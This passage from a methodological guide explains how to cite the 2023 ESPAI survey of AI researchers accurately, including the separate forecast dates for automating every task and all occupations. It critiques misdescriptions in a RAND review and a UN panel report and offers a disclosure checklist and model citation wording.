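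Pooling is defensible when there is room for only one forecast and the writer is willing to treat the questions as two wordings of the same milestone. The writer should label the forecast as coming from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, which gives the task and occupation questions equal weight and uses medians. The label should not present the result as the survey's own finding or as the answer to a question anyone was asked. If the argument would fail with either of the separate dates, the writer should give those dates as well.

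One question's result is enough when the claim is only about what that question measured. Someone tracking how HLMI forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023 does not need the FAOL result, and someone planning for automated AI research can cite only the forecast for the occupation of AI researcher. The writer should choose the question before looking at the forecast dates and be able to explain the choice without mentioning them.

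## Writing the passage and checking it against published examples

To be accurate, a citation has to give both dates and describe each milestone as the questionnaire defined it. Published work shows how easily writers can misdescribe the milestones.

### How papers cite the 2023 survey

Adamczewski checked how other researchers had used the 2024 preprint by going through the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing it. Eleven reported no numbers from the survey. One gave forecasts for two narrow tasks (building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model), and one gave only the estimates of extinction risk. Of the remaining seven, six gave a date for HLMI alone and one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL.

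With only seven papers, the true share giving HLMI alone could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, even if the seven had been randomly selected from all the papers that cite a date. They were not, because Google Scholar's ranking determined which papers came first. All 20 papers also date from 2024, so the count does not cover papers that cite the 2025 journal article.

The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. If writers who give only one date were equally likely to choose either, the chance that all six would choose HLMI would be

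(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The count measures omissions, not errors. A paper that reports only HLMI may describe it correctly and omit FAOL for a good reason, and a paper that reports both may describe them wrongly.

### RAND's report on forecasting AGI

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is more complete than most of the papers in that count. It gives both dates and how far each had moved since 2022, and it warns that estimates are "highly sensitive to definitional and methodological choices". A reader could still misunderstand both milestones.

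Sarma and colleagues write in the summary that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This contradicts the questionnaire, which defined FAOL by what machines "could be built" to do and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

This slip turns the 69-year gap into a forecast of how slowly AI will spread. A reader would conclude that researchers expect the technology in 2047 and expect employers to take another seven decades to adopt it. The review also mentions that productivity gains from electricity in US manufacturing came two to four decades after its initial adoption, so AI would seem likely to spread much more slowly than electricity did. A government official might conclude that workers will have decades of warning after the machines exist. The survey did not ask how long adoption would take, so it doesn't support any of these conclusions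 about its pace.

The other important slip concerns HLMI. In their second chapter, Sarma and colleagues define it by the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's wording from a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. In the third chapter they apply this definition to the 2023 result and contrast it with FAOL. But respondents in 2023 were forecasting machines that could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

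Under the definition of HLMI that AI Impacts used, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, so the 69-year gap needs an explanation. If a passage wrongly uses Müller and Bostrom's definition, the gap no longer looks strange. Machines that could match a typical person in 80 of 100 professions would meet that definition but not the definition of FAOL, so readers would naturally expect FAOL later.

The wrong definition also makes researchers look more cautious than they were. Müller and Bostrom's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI as the 2023 survey defines it, so a forecast of 2047 for HLMI implies a date no later than 2047 for their milestone, and respondents might well have given an earlier one. The review's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to "most economically valuable work", is also easier to meet than the 2023 definition of HLMI, so 2047 may also be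 too late as a date for AGI.

Both slips make the survey look more consistent than it is. The review also attributes the gap to deployment in its summary, to the difference between definitions in a footnote, and to a framing effect in its third chapter. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write that they do not know the cause.

Some other details are slightly off but matter much less. Sarma and colleagues write that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, but in the 2023 survey, asking for percentages instead of years moved the HLMI date by 17 years. They also write that the two milestones differ by "more than 69 years", when the published difference is exactly 69.

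The errors survived careful checking. Sarma and colleagues list "conflated distinct concepts" among the recurring faults they found in the language models' drafts, and each coauthor then checked every reference independently. But confirming that the cited article exists and gives the year 2047 would not have caught the wrong definition, since both are true. Catching it requires comparing the review's description of the milestone with the questionnaire. Nobody outside the project can tell whether a model or a person introduced the error.

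### International assessments

The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, partly to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The executive summary and the chapter on evidence in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describe progress through measurements. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Neither the summary nor the chapter cites ESPAI or gives a date for HLMI or FAOL.

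Leaving the survey out is reasonable, because measurements show how fast AI has been improving and don't depend on what a respondent understood by "task". But a reader in government who wants to know what researchers expect will need another source.

The panel compares progress with expert opinion in one place, where it reports that AI reached gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". The panel cites a reference but doesn't say who the experts were, what they were forecasting, when they made the forecast or what probability they gave. These details matter because an expert who gave a 1% chance of a gold medal by 2025 would have been badly wrong, but one who gave 30% would not. ESPAI can't supply the missing forecasts because it asked about a different mathematics competition, the Putnam.

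The panel's reference list also includes Karger and colleagues' survey of economists twice, once as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and once under the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Anyone counting sources could mistake these entries for two surveys, and could make the same mistake with ESPAI's 2024 preprint and 2025 article.

These assessments go out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates that autumn before a second edition came out in February 2026. The UN panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). A writer who takes a survey date from any such assessment, or from a website such as Our World in Data, should record which version it came from and check the date against the survey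 article.

### A checklist for citing the survey

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets rules for what survey researchers should disclose. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code, and AAPOR expects the same of everyone who does survey research. It also publishes the most urgent requirements separately, as *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026).

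Most of these rules apply to people releasing their own results. For people citing someone else's research, AAPOR has a shorter rule, which is to describe it accurately, including its methodology, content and comparability. The checklist below applies this rule to the 2023 survey and lists the closest AAPOR rule for each item.

| Item | What to report for ESPAI 2023 | Closest AAPOR rule |
|---|---|---|
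| Exact wording | "Every task" or "all occupations", done "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Give the exact wording, instructions and relevant context on release |
| Both results | 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations | Give a balanced and accurate account of the findings |
| Date of fieldwork | October 5–24, 2023 | Give the dates on release |
| Sample size per question | 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations | Give the total on release, and subgroup sizes within 30 days of a request |
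| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Give the instructions on release |
| Spread of answers | Chance within 20 years, middle 70% of answers: 4% to 75% for tasks, 0% to 30% for occupations | None |
| How the year was calculated | Average of curves fitted to each person's three answers | Describe data processing on release, and give model details within 30 days of a request |
| Unexplained cause | The organizers do not know why the dates differ | Do not imply more confidence than the data support |
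| Newer evidence | AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since | None |

AAPOR requires disclosure of the question's wording and "any preceding contextual information that might reasonably be expected to influence responses". In ESPAI, this context includes the HLMI block's assumption about science and the FAOL block's earlier questions about single occupations, both of which Grace and colleagues disclose. A writer who quotes only the two definitions leaves out context that may have helped cause the gap.

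Sample size is easy to get wrong, because 2,778 is the most prominent number in the article. That is how many people took the survey, but only 774 of their answers went into the FAOL forecast. Precision increases with the square root of the number of answers, and

√(2,778 / 774) ≈ 1.9

so using the larger number would make the FAOL result look almost twice as precise as it is.

AAPOR asks for sampling error where it applies, but not for the spread of answers. An article could therefore follow AAPOR's rules and print a narrow confidence interval around the average forecast without mentioning how much respondents disagreed. For ESPAI, the spread is more informative than the interval, because readers are far more likely to underestimate disagreement among researchers than to worry about how precisely the survey measured their average.

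The rules also have no equivalent of the last item, since researchers can't report what happens after they release a survey. The person citing it has to do that. The date of fieldwork matters here too, because a reader who sees "Grace et al., 2025" may assume the forecasts date from 2025. RAND's summary gives the HLMI date with a 2025 citation and compares it with a survey "just one year earlier". Without the footnote, which gives the year as 2023, a reader might think the change took place between 2024 and 2025.

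AAPOR requires some information that a short citation can leave out, such as who funded the research, how the researchers recruited participants, whether they paid them and how they weighted the answers. A longer report that relies heavily on ESPAI should include at least the 15% response rate and the funders, which Grace and colleagues name as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

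Some journals apply the same standard to research that uses other people's data. Authors use a template called *Appendix A* to provide the information AAPOR requires for every data source in an article, and the journal prints it with the final version. This would be excessive for a single sentence about ESPAI, but it would suit a paper whose argument depends on the forecast dates.

AAPOR also tells researchers to correct errors in their own work, and factual distortions of their data by others, in a public forum as similar as possible to the original one. It distinguishes such distortions from differences of interpretation. Writing that FAOL requires deployment is a factual error, because the recorded instruction to respondents contradicts it. Calling the gap a framing effect is an interpretation, which is defensible if the writer adds that nobody has established the cause.

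### The checklist applied to three texts

The next table applies the checklist to three descriptions of the 2023 results: the abstract of the journal article, RAND's account in its summary and its section on expert surveys, and a short description that Adamczewski recommends for reporting the combined forecast.

| Item | Grace and colleagues, abstract | Sarma and colleagues | Adamczewski, suggested text |
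|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Paraphrase, without the cost condition | Paraphrase in the summary, another survey's definition later | Paraphrase that merges the questions |
| Both results | Yes | Yes | One combined result |
| Date of fieldwork | October 2023 | 2023 | No |
| Sample size per question | Total only | No | No |
| Feasibility or adoption | Clear for occupations only | Adoption, incorrectly, for FAOL | Feasibility |
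| Spread of answers | No | No | Yes |
| How the year was calculated | No | Calls it a median | Refers to "the median expert" |
| Unexplained cause | No | Gives three different causes | No |
| Newer evidence | Not applicable | Yes | No |

None of the three is complete, though an abstract can't be expected to include everything. The abstract handles the most important items well. It gives both results in consecutive sentences, with a 10% year and a 50% year for each, and mentions the assumption about undisrupted science only where it applies. A writer who copied those two sentences and added "these are dates for what machines could do" would avoid every serious mistake in the RAND review.

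Adamczewski's text is the only one to show how far respondents disagreed. It gives the range for the middle half of experts at both dates, which for 2103 still ran from 25% to 100%. It also makes clear that the question was about feasibility. But it begins by saying that experts "were asked when it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations", so readers would not suspect that there were two questions, with answers 69 years apart. Adamczewski acknowledges simplifying in another way, since no expert gave an answer for 2048 or 2103.

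An even shorter version, for writers with very little space, is that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This fairly summarizes the middle 60% of the combined forecast, but it leaves out the 20% chance of automation before 2048, which may matter most to someone deciding whether to prepare.

### A model passage

The following passage covers the whole checklist in about 120 words.

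> In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines could work "better and more cheaply than human workers". One group of 1,714 people, told to assume no major disruption to science, was asked about "every task", and their average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 people were asked about "all occupations", and their average forecast reached 50% in 2116. Both dates are for when machines could do the work, not when they would be adopted. Each date comes from averaging curves fitted to individual answers, which varied widely. For example, the middle 70% of estimates of the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. The organizers do not know why the two dates are so far apart. Both forecasts predate AI's major mathematical results of 2026, and AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers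 again.

The passage needs to cite the journal article by Grace and colleagues for the dates, definitions and sample sizes, and Adamczewski's reanalysis for the range of estimates. The last sentence of the passage will need updating most often. A writer who has the HLMI and FAOL dates from the 2024 survey should use them in place of the 2023 dates or beside them.

If the passage has to be shorter, the writer can cut the method of calculation first, then the sample sizes. Readers can look these up, and omitting them doesn't mislead. The second date and the word "feasibility" should stay, because without them a reader is likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

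Writing "between 2047 and 2116" to save space would also be a mistake, because readers would take it for a range of uncertainty, with 2047 as the earliest plausible date. But the average HLMI forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and the FAOL forecast gave only a 50% chance by 2116.

A one-sentence version can keep the most important items:

> AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. Their average forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A separate group was asked about all occupations instead, and its average forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The organizers do not know why the two forecasts differ.

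"Could do" carries the point about feasibility, and "a separate group" prevents readers from thinking that the same people gave both dates.

In a table that compares several surveys, both results should share a row:

| Survey | Fieldwork | Milestone (feasibility, not adoption) | People answering | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | October 5–24, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than human workers at (a) every task, (b) all occupations | (a) 1,714, (b) 774 | (a) 2027, (b) 2037 | (a) 2047, (b) 2116 |

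Separate rows would be slightly easier to read, but someone copying from the table could then take only one. A note below the table should state that the cause of the difference is unknown and that the years come from averaged curves, especially if other rows use medians of people's answers.

### Correcting a faulty sentence

Consider the sentence "Experts expect human-level AI by 2047." It's short and easy to remember, and it cites a real number, but almost every word needs to change. A better version is:

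> AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but those asked about every occupation put the 50% point at 2116.

"Experts" becomes "AI researchers surveyed in October 2023" because the respondents were experts in AI but not in forecasting. Adding the date also changes "expect" to the past tense. The present tense suggests that researchers still hold these views after three years of rapid progress.

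"Expect" becomes "gave, on average, a 50% chance". Expecting something by 2047 usually means thinking it will probably have happened by then, but in the average forecast, it was equally likely not to have happened. The new wording includes "on average" because individual answers varied so much.

"Human-level AI" becomes "machines could outperform people at every task, and at lower cost". The original phrase suggests a machine about as capable as a person, so a system that matched a typical doctor, lawyer and engineer might reasonably count. That system would not meet the survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The faulty sentence therefore makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI later than they may have. The word "could" shows that the forecast is about feasibility.

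The last clause adds the FAOL date, and the words "those asked about every occupation" make clear that the date differs because the question was different. The two dates do not belong to two camps of researchers, so it would also be wrong to write "experts disagree about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2047 or 2116".

The corrected sentence is about six times as long as the original and may not fit in a headline or chart label. In that case, it is better to leave out the year. "AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the question" is accurate and about as short as the faulty sentence.
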